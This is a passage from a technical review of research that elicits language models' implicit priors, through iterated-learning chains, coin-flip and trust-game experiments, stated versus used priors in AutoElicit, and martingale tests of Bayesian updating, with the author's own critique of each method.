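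The chain reveals the prior only if the model samples its answers from the posterior. With any prior on A above about 0.64, a model that always gave the more probable hypothesis would answer A after either observation. Its chain would show a 100% share for A whether the prior was 0.7 or 0.95. Researchers dispute whether language models sample from the posterior. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) re-examines the question using coin flips, for which Zhu and Griffiths recovered a prior concentrated near 0 and 1.

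The program must also draw evidence from the same likelihood GPT-4 uses, so running a chain still requires an assumption about that likelihood. If GPT-4 uses a man's age only to rule out shorter lifespans, the chain will settle on a prior that favours long lives too much, just as inference from single answers would.

### Priors about causes

Zhu and Griffiths' most demanding test concerned cause and effect. GPT-4 read about a gene that might turn on in fragments of DNA, and a protein that might affect it. The gene can turn on by itself with a background strength *w*₀, and the protein has a strength *w*₁. If the protein promotes activation, the gene turns on with probability 1 − (1 − *w*₀)(1 − *w*₁). If it prevents activation, the probability is *w*₀(1 − *w*₁). With a background strength of 0.3 and a protein strength of 0.7, these probabilities are 0.79 and 0.09.

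Each prompt gave two counts: how many of 16 fragments exposed to the protein had the gene turned on, and how many of 16 unexposed fragments did. GPT-4 then predicted what would happen in samples of 100, and the program used its predictions as the two strengths for generating the next prompt. The chains started from four combinations of weak and strong causes, and converged by the seventh step for promoting causes and the eighth for preventing ones. The resulting priors looked much like those Yeung and Griffiths obtained from people in 2015. Four other cover stories about promoting causes, including one about dogs that wag their tails to music, also gave priors resembling the human ones.

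Zhu and Griffiths then checked whether the elicited prior could predict other answers. They collected new causal judgements from GPT-4 with samples of 8, 16 and 32 fragments, and compared these judgements with the predictions of three Bayesian models that differed only in their priors. One model used the elicited prior, and another used a uniform prior, under which all strengths are equally likely. The third used a "sparse and strong" prior, based on a theory that people expect causes to be few and powerful.

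| Type of cause | Measure | Uniform prior | Sparse and strong prior | Elicited prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promoting | Correlation (higher is better) | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Promoting | Typical error (lower is better) | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Preventing | Correlation (higher is better) | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Preventing | Typical error (lower is better) | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.27 |

The elicited prior did best on three of the four measures. The exception was its error for preventing causes, which was slightly larger than the uniform prior's, although its correlation was clearly higher. For these causes, its predictions rose and fell with GPT-4's judgements but were somewhat off in level or scale.

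Zhu and Griffiths conclude that they recovered GPT-4's implicit prior. The table supports only the weaker claim that the chains captured something real about how GPT-4 judges causes. A uniform prior does nearly as well on most measures, perhaps because any prior has little effect with samples of this size. The sparse and strong prior was also at a disadvantage because its one adjustable number came from human data. Setting that number to zero turns it into the uniform prior, so a version tuned to GPT-4 could have done at least as well as the uniform one.

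### Lifespans, films and pharaohs

Zhu and Griffiths used six everyday quantities that Lewandowsky and colleagues had given to people. They chose extreme starting values, such as 150 years for a lifespan and $3 billion for a film's takings. The lifespan chains converged in two steps and the cake-baking chains in three, but the poem chains took ten and the film chains eleven. Each chain had only 12 steps, so the film prior comes from chains that had barely converged.

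The peaks of GPT-4's distributions matched the human ones. However, Zhu and Griffiths had the human results only as figures in published papers, so they made all their comparisons with people by putting the plots side by side and judging by eye. When they say the priors "align", they mean that the shapes look alike and peak in similar places. They did not measure how far apart the priors are.

GPT-4 and people differed most clearly on the reigns of pharaohs. People overestimate how long pharaohs ruled, apparently because they apply modern lifespans to ancient Egypt, and GPT-4's predictions were more realistic. This counts against the idea that the model has simply absorbed what the average person believes. GPT-4 may have learned from texts that report how long particular pharaohs ruled, which few undergraduates have read.

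In the published version, Zhu and Griffiths add that GPT-4's priors are often less variable than people's. This is hard to interpret because the human distributions pool the answers of 35 people, who may well have had different priors, so they could be wider than any one person's. GPT-4's answers could also be narrower than its prior. The best single guess for a man's lifespan stays near 75 from youth into middle age, so a model that gave its best guess instead of a random draw would produce a sharp peak there even if its prior were as wide as the real distribution.

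A test on new predictions, like the one for causes, might have helped. Zhu and Griffiths didn't run one for these quantities, arguing that a uniform likelihood makes the posterior depend only on the prior. This seems mistaken, because a likelihood of 1 divided by the total still favours smaller totals. Even if the posterior did depend only on the prior, new predictions would show whether the recovered prior was right.

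### Forecasts of events that haven't happened

Zhu and Griffiths also used chains on questions that GPT-4 tended to avoid. When asked directly when superhuman AI would arrive, GPT-4 usually apologised and gave a vague range, so they split each event into two stages. The prompt supposed that AI had reached human level by a certain year and asked when it might surpass people in all areas. The program then drew a new year for the first stage uniformly between 2024 and the model's answer. They paired renewable energy with zero carbon emissions, and a Moon colony with a Mars colony, in the same way.

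GPT-4's median answers were 2042 for superhuman AI, 2045 for zero emissions and 2050 for a Mars colony. For comparison, Zhu and Griffiths cite a 2023 survey in which experts gave a 50% chance of superhuman AI by 2047. GPT-4's date for superhuman AI is a 2024 result about one model whose knowledge ended in 2023.

This result is also less secure than the lifespan results. Drawing a man's age uniformly makes sense because you could meet him at any point in his life, but there is no similar reason to think human-level AI is equally likely to arrive in any year between 2024 and the arrival of superhuman AI. The choice matters because the program's draws can produce a plausible date with almost no help from GPT-4's expectations. A model that always answered "ten years after human-level AI" would give a chain with a median of about 2043, even if it had no expectation about when either stage would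 come. Ruling this out would require checking how GPT-4's answers depend on the year in the prompt, or varying the rule for drawing that year to see whether the median moves.

Zhu and Griffiths suggest that researchers could avoid some surveys by using priors elicited from models, in place of human priors, as a starting hypothesis. On topics with no human data, this assumes that the models' priors resemble human ones, as Zhu and Griffiths found by visual comparison on other topics.

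### Trust between players

In *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026) extended the method to 20 models and made the comparison numerically instead of by eye. They used the Trust Game, in which player A sends part of a $10 budget to player B. The experimenter triples the amount, and B decides how much to return. The share B returns measures B's trustworthiness.

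Each prompt described five earlier exchanges, in which A had sent $1, $3, $5, $7 and $9, and the model predicted what fraction the next player B would return. The program treated this prediction as the probability that B returns each dollar received and used it to simulate five new exchanges. Since B receives $75 in all, each step is equivalent to estimating a coin's bias from 75 tosses and then tossing a coin with that bias another 75 times. Yan and colleagues ran 270 chains of 30 steps for each model, starting from nine values between 0.1 and 0.9. The chains typically converged within 20 steps.

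Yan and colleagues took the human distribution from a meta-analysis of Trust Games between people, in which the average share returned was 0.372, with a standard deviation of 0.114. GPT-4.1 came closest to this distribution, with a KL divergence of 0.130. Grok-4.1-Fast and GPT-5.2 predicted lower returns than people make. Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B had distributions with two peaks, which they interpret as a mixture of strategies.

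They also tested whether the elicited prior predicted GPT-4.1's choices when the model played as B after seeing one earlier exchange. The elicited prior, with a typical error of 0.119, did clearly better than a uniform prior (0.161) but only a little better than using the human distribution as the prior (0.127).

Two features of the design complicate the comparison with people. The human data show what players returned, whereas the chains elicit a model's predictions of what another player will return. A generous person may still expect little from strangers. The model is also prompted for a prediction, which Yan and colleagues describe as the posterior mean, while the convergence argument requires a random draw from the posterior. If a model had exactly the human distribution as its prior and reported exact posterior means, its chain would centre on the right value but have a standard deviation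 of about 0.078 instead of 0.114. KL divergence depends on a distribution's width as well as its centre, so this could affect which model looks most human.

Yan and colleagues also tested whether models' scores on three benchmarks correlate with how closely their priors resemble people's. Models that scored as riskier on a safety benchmark tended to have more human-like priors (r = −0.58 between risk score and KL divergence, p = 0.039). The benchmarks for following instructions and for users' preferences showed no significant relationship. With three tests, one result of this strength could easily be chance.

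They then used GPT-4.1 as a substitute for human players and changed the description of player A. The average share that it expected B to return ranged from 0.298 to 0.447 across descriptions that included a doctor, an AI, Elon Musk and Mahatma Gandhi. To explain the differences, they elicited priors for four invented characters who were high or low in warmth and competence, and fitted a formula:

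$$\text{share returned} = 0.184 + 0.161\,W + 0.017\,C + 0.086\,WC$$

Here *W* is warmth and *C* is competence, each 0 for low and 1 for high. High competence alone raises the expected share from 0.184 to only 0.201, while high warmth alone raises it to 0.345 and both together raise it to 0.448. Psychologists have found that people similarly prioritize warmth when they judge one another.

GPT-4.1 also rated the warmth and competence of the real people and occupations. It rated Musk 0.40 for warmth and 0.99 for competence, and the formula predicts a share of about 0.30 from these ratings. It rated Gandhi 0.95 and 0.90, which gives a predicted share of about 0.43. Across all the descriptions, the formula explained 81% of the variation in the elicited averages. Because GPT-4.1 supplied both the ratings and the expected shares, this is good evidence that it applies the same stereotypes consistently.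 Testing whether people would treat Musk and Gandhi so differently in a real Trust Game would require human players.

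## Coin flips and the problem of false priors

One prior that Zhu and Griffiths recovered from GPT-4 looks odd. It implies that the model assigns high probability to coins that land almost always on heads or almost always on tails, and low probability to fair coins.

Each prompt reported ten flips and asked for a single value for the number of heads in a larger set of 100. The program divided the answer by 100 and used the result as the probability of heads when simulating ten new flips for the next prompt. The 100 chains of prompts started from probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and after 12 steps most were close to 0 or 1. Zhu and Griffiths read this as a U-shaped prior and concluded that it matches the human one.

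Their human evidence, which wasn't about coins, came partly from how often English texts use phrases for different probabilities and partly from *The evolution of frequency distributions* (Reali and Griffiths, 2009). In that study, students learned two competing names for each of several unfamiliar objects. Each student then named every object ten times, and the next student learned from those choices. By the fourth student in each chain, every object had only one name left. The prior that best fitted these choices was a Beta distribution, one of a standard family of curves over probabilities, with both parameters at 0.026. When the two parameters are equal, the curve is U-shaped if they are below 1, flat if they are 1, and humped around one half if they are higher.

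Reali and Griffiths also ran chains with coins, to check that the method doesn't produce a U shape for every task. The first person in each chain saw nine flips land one way and one the other, which the experimenter arranged by secretly switching to a two-headed or two-tailed coin. In nine of the ten chains, people's predictions drifted back towards an even split. The best-fitting prior had parameters of 4.38, which make it hump-shaped. So even if GPT-4 has a U-shaped prior about coins, people's prior has the opposite shape.

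### What copying does to ten flips

In *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, Andrea Cui and Pengfei Yu propose a more mundane explanation. A model that sees 3 heads in 10 flips and has to name a number out of 100 may just answer 30. If it always repeats the observed proportion, the number of heads in the next prompt comes from ten flips of a coin whose probability of heads is that proportion.

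Once the chain reaches 0 or 10 heads, it stays there. After 0 heads, the model answers 0, so the program simulates a coin that never lands on heads. After 10, the simulated coin always lands on heads. Any other count can lead to either 0 or 10, so every chain eventually ends at one of them.

The starting count determines how often each trap wins. A coin with a 0.3 probability of heads gives three heads in ten flips on average, so the expected count never changes from one step to the next. For chains that start at 3 heads, the average must still be 3 when every chain has reached 0 or 10:

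$$3 = 10 \times P(\text{all heads}) + 0 \times P(\text{all tails}), \qquad P(\text{all heads}) = 0.3$$

So 30% of these chains end at "always heads" and 70% at "always tails". If the starting points are placed evenly around one half, as in the GPT-4 experiment, the pooled results form a symmetrical U shape.

It also takes shape at a misleading speed. Let *p* be the current proportion and *p′* the next one. The average of *p′* is *p* and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*)/10, which gives

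$$E[p'(1-p')] = p - \left(p^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{10}\right) = 0.9\,p(1-p)$$

The quantity *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25 for a fair coin and zero at the traps. Its average shrinks by a tenth at every step, so after 12 steps it is 0.9¹², or 28%, of its starting value. By then a chain that started at 5 heads has about a 60% chance of being stuck. A plot of the chains would show a U that deepens at every step, much as it would if the model were settling on its prior.

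A statistical check for convergence may not help. Zhu and Griffiths report that the coin chains converged after a single step, according to a Mann-Whitney test, yet they also describe the distribution as moving gradually towards the U shape. The test mainly detects whether one set of numbers tends to be higher than another. Under copying, the average stays the same while the values spread out, so the test could easily detect no change between successive steps.

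Reali and Griffiths had already shown that a chain of learners who give a best estimate, instead of a random draw from the posterior, is equivalent to a model of genetic drift, in which chance alone can eliminate a gene variant from a small population. But their word chains lost much more variation than drift would predict. Copying would have left about two thirds of the original variation after four learners, and none remained. The U shape is therefore much better supported for people choosing words than for GPT-4 and coins.

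### Changing the starting point

The copying account is easy to test. If the model copies, the share of chains ending at "always heads" should rise with the starting count, whereas if a chain samples from the posterior, its end distribution should be the same wherever it starts. Cui and Yu ran the coin chains from every starting count between 0 and 10 on six models, at temperature 1 and with nearly the same prompt as in the GPT-4 experiment.

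| Model | Where the coin chains ended | Did the start matter? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | At 0 or 1, in the shares copying predicts | Yes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | In a hump around 0.5 | No |
| Claude 3 Haiku | In a hump around 0.5 | No |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Mostly at low values, with a tail towards higher ones | No |
| GPT-4o | Almost entirely at 1 | No |
| Gemma-2-2B | Almost entirely at 0 | No |

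Only GPT-4o mini reproduced the U, and it did so by following the copying rule. None of the models that ignored the starting point produced a U.

GPT-4o's result is hard to interpret because the model avoided predicting zero heads, which removed one of the traps. Suppose a model copies every count except 0, where it answers 50 because ten tails in a row seem too odd to extrapolate. Its chains can escape from 0 but not from 10, so they all eventually end at 10. Cui and Yu therefore don't interpret GPT-4o's result as a belief that coins always land on heads, even though it passes their test. They do accept that the model has some expectation against a coin that never lands on heads. Gemma-2-2B showed the opposite pattern, avoiding the all-heads end.

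None of the six models was the version of GPT-4 Turbo that produced the original result, so copying is a likely but unproven explanation of that result. The original chains could show whether GPT-4 was copying. If it was, about 30% of the chains that started from 0.3 and 70% of those that started from 0.7 should have ended near "always heads". Zhu and Griffiths report the pooled distribution, which doesn't show this difference. In the version they published in 2025, they still interpret the result as a U-shaped prior and don't discuss copying, though they acknowledge that the method depends on models answering according to the posterior.

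The lifespan result held up better. In that task, the equivalent of copying is to choose the lifespan that makes the observed age most probable. The likelihood is 1 divided by the lifespan, so a copying model would predict that every man is about to die, and its chain would fall towards age 1. No model did this, and all six settled on much the same distribution from different starting ages. The lifespan priors may be wrong in other ways, but the models were clearly using some knowledge of how long people live.

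### No prior, or no sampling?

Cui and Yu describe copying as a process that elicits no true prior. There is a decent reply to this. With a Beta prior whose parameters both equal *a*, the posterior mean after *h* heads in ten flips is

$$\frac{h + a}{10 + 2a}$$

As *a* shrinks to zero, this becomes *h*/10, the observed proportion. The limiting case, Beta(0,0), gives each probability *p* a weight proportional to 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)). These weights are so large near 0 and 1 that they add up to infinity, which is why statisticians call the prior improper. It is also the most extreme U-shaped prior in the family. A defender of the original reading could therefore say that a model that copies the observed proportion behaves exactly as if it had a U-shaped prior.

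But the observed proportion is also the most probable value under a flat prior. A model that answers 30 after seeing 3 heads may be reporting the mean of one posterior or the peak of another, or it may just be multiplying by ten, and we can't tell which from the answer. So it is too strong to say that the model has no prior. The better diagnosis seems to be that it gave a point estimate where the method requires a random draw. The proof that the chain ends at the prior doesn't apply to point estimates, whether or not the model has a prior.

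Setting the temperature to 1 doesn't guarantee a random draw from the posterior. If the model puts nearly all its probability on "30", it will nearly always answer 30. The prompt also encourages this by asking for a prediction of the number of heads as a single value. A sensible person who was quite unsure about the coin would still respond with a best guess.

You could check for sampling without running a chain by asking the same question a hundred times. After 3 heads in 10 flips, answers drawn from the posterior would average 33 heads per hundred with a standard deviation of 13 under a flat prior, or 30 with a standard deviation of 14 under a prior close to Beta(0,0). A model that copied the observed frequency would answer 30 every time. In a chain, you could also check how fast the average of *p*(1 − *p*) falls. If the model sampled under a prior close to Beta(0,0), the average would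 fall to 9/11 of its value at each step, leaving 9% after 12 steps. If the model copied, it would fall to 9/10 at each step, leaving 28%.

Zhu and Griffiths tested the prior for causes on fresh answers but not the prior for coins, because they thought a prior has too little influence on estimates of proportions. That is often true when the numbers of heads and tails are similar, but not when they are lopsided. After ten tails in a row, the best estimate of the chance of heads is 0.3% under the prior fitted to people's word choices, 8% under a flat prior and 23% under the prior fitted to people's coin predictions, so prompts with such results would have been informative.

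Language models may also sample poorly when asked to. In *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs*, Choi, Gouk and Whitammer (2026) told Llama-3.1-8B to draw whole numbers uniformly from 0 to 99, or values from a standard normal distribution. Separate draws were far from the requested distribution. Producing many draws in one reply improved the overall distribution, but each draw then depended on earlier ones. It is risky to assume that a model samples faithfully from an unstated posterior if it can't reliably sample from a distribution named in its prompt.

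### What the starting-point test can miss

A chain may give the wrong prior even if its final distribution doesn't depend on where it started. Suppose a model has a flat prior and always reports the posterior mean, so that it answers 33 after 3 heads and 8 after none. Its chains have no traps and end in the same distribution from any start. But that distribution is a hump around one half with a standard deviation of 0.22, while a flat prior has a standard deviation of 0.29. An inspector would wrongly conclude that the model's prior favors roughly fair coins. The humps from the two Claude models could have arisen this way, so they are weak evidence that those models share people's prior about coins.

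Choi and colleagues give a more general reason for caution. They build chains in which a model repeatedly redraws one variable given the others, such as a cat's breed given its age and coat. If every value has some chance of being drawn, the chain ends at the same distribution wherever it starts. This holds even when the model's answers contradict one another so badly that no joint distribution could produce them all. Reaching the same distribution from every start therefore rules out competing traps, such as 0 and 10 under copying, but it doesn't show that the chain reflects a prior. They call the end distribution a compromise among the model's answers and find it useful as one.

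The test can also fail a model that samples faithfully from its posterior, if the model has the U-shaped prior fitted to people's word choices. Its chains would converge on that prior, but extremely slowly, because a chain near 0 or 1 rarely leaves. Each step removes only about half a percent of the gap between the expected count and 5. After 12 steps 94% of the gap remains, and halving it would take more than 130 steps, so on a short run this model would look much like a copier. With Beta(0,0), the chain would always depend on its start, because 0 and 10 become what Griffiths and Kalish call sinks, states that a chain enters and cannot leave. Independence from the start is therefore necessary for a true prior only if the prior is proper and the chains are long enough. Short chains are least trustworthy for U-shaped priors.

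Other checks can catch errors that this one misses. One is to run the coin chains with one flip per prompt and again with ten. Griffiths and Kalish proved that when learners sample, the end distribution doesn't depend on how much evidence each of them sees. It generally does when learners pick the most probable answer. For the flat-prior model that reports posterior means, the standard deviation would change from 0.17 to 0.22, which would show that the model isn't sampling.

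An even simpler test gives the model no evidence. With nothing to update on, the posterior is the prior, so a model that samples from it should give the same distribution of answers when asked directly as it does at the end of a chain. A blog post, *Eliciting priors from LLMs by Gibbs Sampling* (2024), made this comparison for cake-baking times. GPT-4o's chains clustered at 30, 45 and 60 minutes, but 100 direct answers gave a quite different distribution. The distribution of 1,200 direct answers looked the same as that of the first 100, so the difference wasn't due to too few samples. The experiment was small and informal, the two prompts were worded slightly differently, and 14 of the 100 chains failed to return a whole number. Still, at least one of the two distributions can't be GPT-4o's prior for cake-baking times.

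### Coins without chains

Later coin experiments have mostly looked at how predictions change as flips accumulate. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) reports that models often start with biased expectations about a coin and tend to disregard a bias stated in the prompt, relying more on the flips they see. Their later predictions are consistent with Bayes' rule, and most of the remaining error comes from a poor prior. This suggests that models do have expectations about coins that chains of typed answers can easily miss.

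*BayesBench* (2026) describes an experiment in which models saw up to 100 flips of coins with a 25%, 50% or 75% chance of heads. After each flip the experimenters recorded the probability a model gave to heads on the next one. For a Bayesian reasoner this number is the posterior mean, so the measurement doesn't require the model to sample anything. But a single number can't show how wide the posterior is.

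Smaller models' predictions often stayed too close to one half, while larger models' predictions often moved towards 0 or 1, even where a Bayesian with a flat prior would have stayed far from either. Copying the observed proportion can't explain this, because the predictions would then settle near 75% for a coin that lands on heads three times in four. A U-shaped prior can't explain it either, since 100 flips would overwhelm almost any prior. Perhaps the larger models treated "Predict the next flip" as a request for the more likely side, and gave a high probability to heads being the right answer.

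## Priors a model states and priors it uses

A researcher can ask a model to state its prior as a mean and a standard deviation instead of inferring it from a chain of answers. *AutoElicit*, first posted in November 2024, does this to help predict urinary tract infections in people with dementia from sensors in their homes. Each label requires a urine sample and a clinician, so labelled examples are scarce, and a good prior would reduce the number needed. *AutoElicit* also tests whether a language model relies on its stated prior when it makes predictions itself. Apparently it doesn't, though part of the gap between the stated prior and the one it uses may come from how the gap was measured.

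### Asking for a prior

The priors concern the coefficients of a linear model, which multiplies each feature (such as bathroom use) by a coefficient and adds up the results. If the outcome is a number, the total is the prediction. If the outcome is yes or no, the total is the log odds of yes. The procedure has four steps:

1. Write a description of the expert role that the language model should play, and another of the task. The task description names the features but contains no data.
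2. Have a language model rephrase each description ten times, and pair every role with every task to make 100 prompts.
3. For each prompt, ask for the mean and standard deviation of a bell curve for each coefficient.
4. Combine the 100 bell curves for each coefficient into one distribution.

In symbols, the prior for a coefficient θ is

$$p(\theta) = \sum_{k=1}^{100} \pi_k \, \mathcal{N}(\theta \mid \mu_k, \sigma_k^2)$$

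where μ and σ come from the answer to prompt *k*, and the weights π are random numbers that add up to one. Ordinary statistical software then updates this prior on real examples, so the language model never has to apply Bayes' rule.

The researchers compared priors from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and a compressed 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 with an uninformative prior, a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every coefficient. They tested the priors on a synthetic task, the infection data (371 labelled days from 78 people) and public datasets on heart disease, hypothyroidism, diabetes and breast cancer. On every dataset, and for every number of training examples, at least one language model's prior did best.

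The infection result is the most convincing, because those data are private and no language model could have trained on them. By contrast, GPT-3.5 Turbo could reproduce the opening rows of two of the public datasets exactly. All three stated priors beat the uninformative one at every training size. With about 15 labels, they reached an accuracy that the uninformative prior reached only after another 220 days of label collection. The 220 days is an estimate, because the researchers drew training examples at random from the whole study instead of using the earliest ones.

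Stated priors can also be overconfident. When told only that the synthetic outcome was linear in three unnamed features, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave average coefficients of 0.50, −0.32 and 0.56, with standard deviations of 0.14 or less. Nothing in the prompt justified this precision, and the uninformative prior led to better predictions.

### Fitting a prior to the model's own predictions

The researchers found the prior that GPT-3.5 Turbo uses by having it act as the linear model. Each prompt described the task, asked for linear predictions and supplied 25 sets of random feature values, but no labelled examples. For yes-or-no outcomes, they asked for probabilities and converted them to log odds. They found the coefficients that best reproduced the 25 predictions. With a single feature, for instance, predictions of 3, 5 and 7 at feature values of 0, 1 and 2 would give a coefficient of 2.

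They treated each set of fitted coefficients as one sample from the prior the model uses. Five repetitions for each of 100 prompts gave 500 samples. They compared these samples with the stated prior using the energy statistic, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1.

| Dataset | Outcome | Distance between stated and used priors |
|---|---|---|
| Urinary tract infection | Yes or no | 0.39 |
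| Diabetes | Number | 0.38 |
| Breast cancer | Yes or no | 0.31 |
| Heart disease | Yes or no | 0.18 |
| Hypothyroidism | Yes or no | 0.15 |

The fitted coefficients often clustered around zero, as if the features hardly mattered, while the stated priors usually leaned clearly positive or negative. The researchers suspect that the model has the relevant knowledge but can't use it when making predictions.

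I think the distances overstate the disagreement, because a Bayesian's best prediction averages over its prior. To predict a numerical outcome, a Bayesian would use the mean coefficients every time, so the fitted coefficients would have almost no spread even if the prior were wide. The same mistake of treating a best guess as a random draw undermined the coin chains. With a bell-curve prior, a perfectly consistent model predicting this way would score 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.29.

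Another problem is that, when the outcome is yes or no, an uncertain prior centered on a strong effect can look like a prior centered on a weak one. Suppose a model's prior for a coefficient has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. At a feature value of 5, a coefficient of exactly 1 implies a probability of 99%, but averaging over the prior gives about 83%, the same as a coefficient of about 0.3. This can't explain the diabetes result, because the outcome there is a number.

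### What a gap could mean

The simplest explanation is that the model does not act on what it states, and the synthetic task gives the clearest evidence for this. When the prompt contained the full equation, *y* = 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ + *x*₃, GPT-3.5 Turbo stated priors tightly centred on the right coefficients. Yet its predictions were poor and tended not to be negative. It could report the coefficients but not apply them, which looks more like weak arithmetic than a hidden belief.

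Another explanation is that the model isn't using a linear rule, in which case the fitted coefficients don't describe its beliefs. The researchers' linear fits reproduced the model's predictions well on all five medical datasets before it saw any examples, but only on heart disease and diabetes after it saw 25 labelled examples. Even a good fit is ambiguous, because a model that gave nearly the same answer every time would also fit a linear rule, with coefficients near zero.

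The prompts used for the table contained no evidence to update on, so a failure to follow Bayes' rule can't explain the distances. Such a failure matters when an inspector infers a prior from answers the model gave after seeing evidence. To test for this, the researchers took the prior fitted to GPT-3.5 Turbo's predictions, updated it on 25 examples with ordinary software, and compared the result with the coefficients fitted after the model had seen the same examples. The average distance was 0.02 for diabetes and 0.04 for heart disease. They interpreted the diabetes result as agreement with Bayes' rule and the heart disease result as a departure from it, though both distances are small compared with the gaps between stated and used priors.

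A model may also have no single stated prior. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked models for probabilities of related events and looked for contradictions. In separate chats, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 50% chance that a Democrat would win the 2028 US presidential election and a 55% chance that someone else would. Almost every combination of model and probability rule produced contradictions more than half the time when the questions were asked in separate chats. Within a single chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma-4-31B. Filbry and colleagues counted every discrepancy, however small, and sampled the answers with some randomness, so these rates don't show how serious the contradictions were. The rates are still a reason to be careful with *AutoElicit*'s mixture, which pools answers from 100 separate prompts.

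### Stated beliefs and decisions

Comparing a model's stated beliefs with its decisions doesn't require fitting coefficients. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate context, for a decision about the same patient. Suppose a model gives patients in two groups the same 30% chance of disease but chooses treatment more often for the group that turns out to be ill. Its decisions contain information about the disease that its stated probability leaves out. A consistent decision-maker who held the stated belief would not produce this pattern, however it weighed different mistakes. The models failed this test, but the discrepancies were small for the strongest models.

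Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used invented data with known probabilities and specified the cost of each mistake. They could therefore divide the loss from a bad decision into two parts:

$$\text{total loss} = \text{loss from a wrong belief} + \text{loss from not acting on the belief}$$

Suppose treatment is worthwhile above a 20% risk and the true risk is 30%. A model that withholds treatment has a wrong belief if it reports a 10% risk, but has failed to act on a correct belief if it reports 30%.

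On the simplest problems, GPT-5.5 made no errors of either kind when it generated intermediate reasoning before answering. Without reasoning, it often failed to act on its stated beliefs, partly because it had difficulty with the decision itself. Even when the prompt supplied the probability, GPT-5.5 without reasoning chose the matching action only 87% to 90% of the time.

With three or five features, wrong beliefs became the main problem for models that had solved the simple cases. Some of these errors may have come from assuming that the risk depended on which features were present, when it actually depended only on how many. The losses fell when Sun and colleagues rescored the answers under that assumption. A model can therefore look like a poor reasoner because it assumed a different likelihood from the one the researchers intended.

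### The martingale test

The martingale property can be used to test how a model updates without knowing its prior, which helps when you are trying to discover that prior. It requires the model's current prediction to equal the average of its possible predictions after the next piece of evidence, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. If you expect that evidence to raise your estimate on average, your estimate should already be higher.

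Take a coin that has landed on heads seven times in ten. With a flat prior, the probability of heads on the next toss is 8/12, or 2/3. Another head would raise the prediction to 9/13, and a tail would lower it to 8/13. The average is

$$\frac{2}{3}\times\frac{9}{13} + \frac{1}{3}\times\frac{8}{13} = \frac{2}{3}$$

Other priors give different numbers but satisfy the same equation, as long as the order of the tosses doesn't matter. Suppose instead that a model raises its prediction too far, to 0.75, after one more head. The average becomes 0.71, so just considering the possible results of the next toss would raise the model's prediction of heads. A model that simply copies the observed proportion of heads also passes this test, so passing proves less than failing.

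*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) was the first paper to use this test against the Bayesian account of language models. It gives the example of a drug trial that has results for 50 of its 100 patients. If a model simulates the other 50, its average prediction should be the same for patient 51 as for patient 100, because the order of the patients is arbitrary and the simulated patients add no information.

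In coin experiments by Falck and colleagues, models saw 50 tosses and then generated more. Over 25 further tosses, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian program, though GPT-4 did not for two of the three coins. Deviations were more common over 100 tosses. Every model in the main comparison except GPT-3.5 clearly failed with numbers drawn from a bell curve. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on a simple medical task written in words. The researchers conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

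This holds as a claim about exact Bayesian inference. The long coin runs are weaker evidence than the others because small errors accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of making an error at each toss has a 63% chance of making at least one in 100 tosses. Falck and colleagues recognise this problem and keep most of their tests short, so the failures on short runs matter more.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept the negative result but ask how much the violations cost. A Bayesian's prediction doesn't depend on the order of the tosses, whereas a transformer's often does. They show that the average error over all orders splits into two parts:

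$$\text{average over orders of } \mathrm{KL}(b \,\|\, q_g) = \mathrm{KL}(b \,\|\, \bar q) + J$$

Here *b* is the Bayesian prediction, *q_g* is the model's prediction when the examples come in order *g*, and *q̄* is the model's prediction averaged over orders. *J*, which is never negative, is the extra error from relying on one order instead of averaging over orders.

After 256 binary observations, Qwen2.5-7B's predictions were only 0.020 bits per observation worse than a Bayesian's, and the 14-billion-parameter version's were 0.011 bits worse. The models' predictions were also closer to the Bayesian's than to the observed proportions, especially when the models had seen few examples. Copying the proportions after a single observation would give every other outcome zero probability, but the models gave some probability to outcomes they hadn't yet seen.

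This is a good defence of the models as predictors, but their priors are still hard to recover. The 0.020 bits correspond to an average error of about four percentage points in each probability. After 192 heads in 256 tosses, replacing a flat prior with one that strongly favours fair coins (as if 20 earlier tosses had split evenly) moves the correct prediction by less than two points. An error that hardly matters for prediction can therefore hide the difference between two very different priors.

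A model's first answer may also differ from the belief it settles on. In *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3.1-8B answered the same multiple-choice question many times in one sequence. Its average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then levelled off. Starting the sequence with five answers sampled separately from the model removed most of the drift, and fine-tuning also reduced it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that stable averages are necessary for the martingale property but don't prove it. The averages could have levelled off just because the model was repeating its earlier answers.

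### Updating with reasoning switched on

Other tests ask a model for its prior, its likelihoods and its posterior, and check whether the three agree. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, find that they often don't. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that they agree more closely in larger pretrained models. By October 2026, however, reasoning before answering seemed to matter more than model size.

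Filbry and colleagues compared the same models with and without reasoning on two tasks. In ProteinWorld, the model reads descriptions of eight invented proteins, with the measurements each tends to produce and a prior probability for each. It then chooses up to six experiments and updates its probabilities after each result. A program computes the correct posterior. In the other task, Twenty Questions with animals, the reference is the model's own judgement of how well each animal fits each answer. This task tests whether the model's overall probabilities follow from those individual judgements by Bayes' rule.

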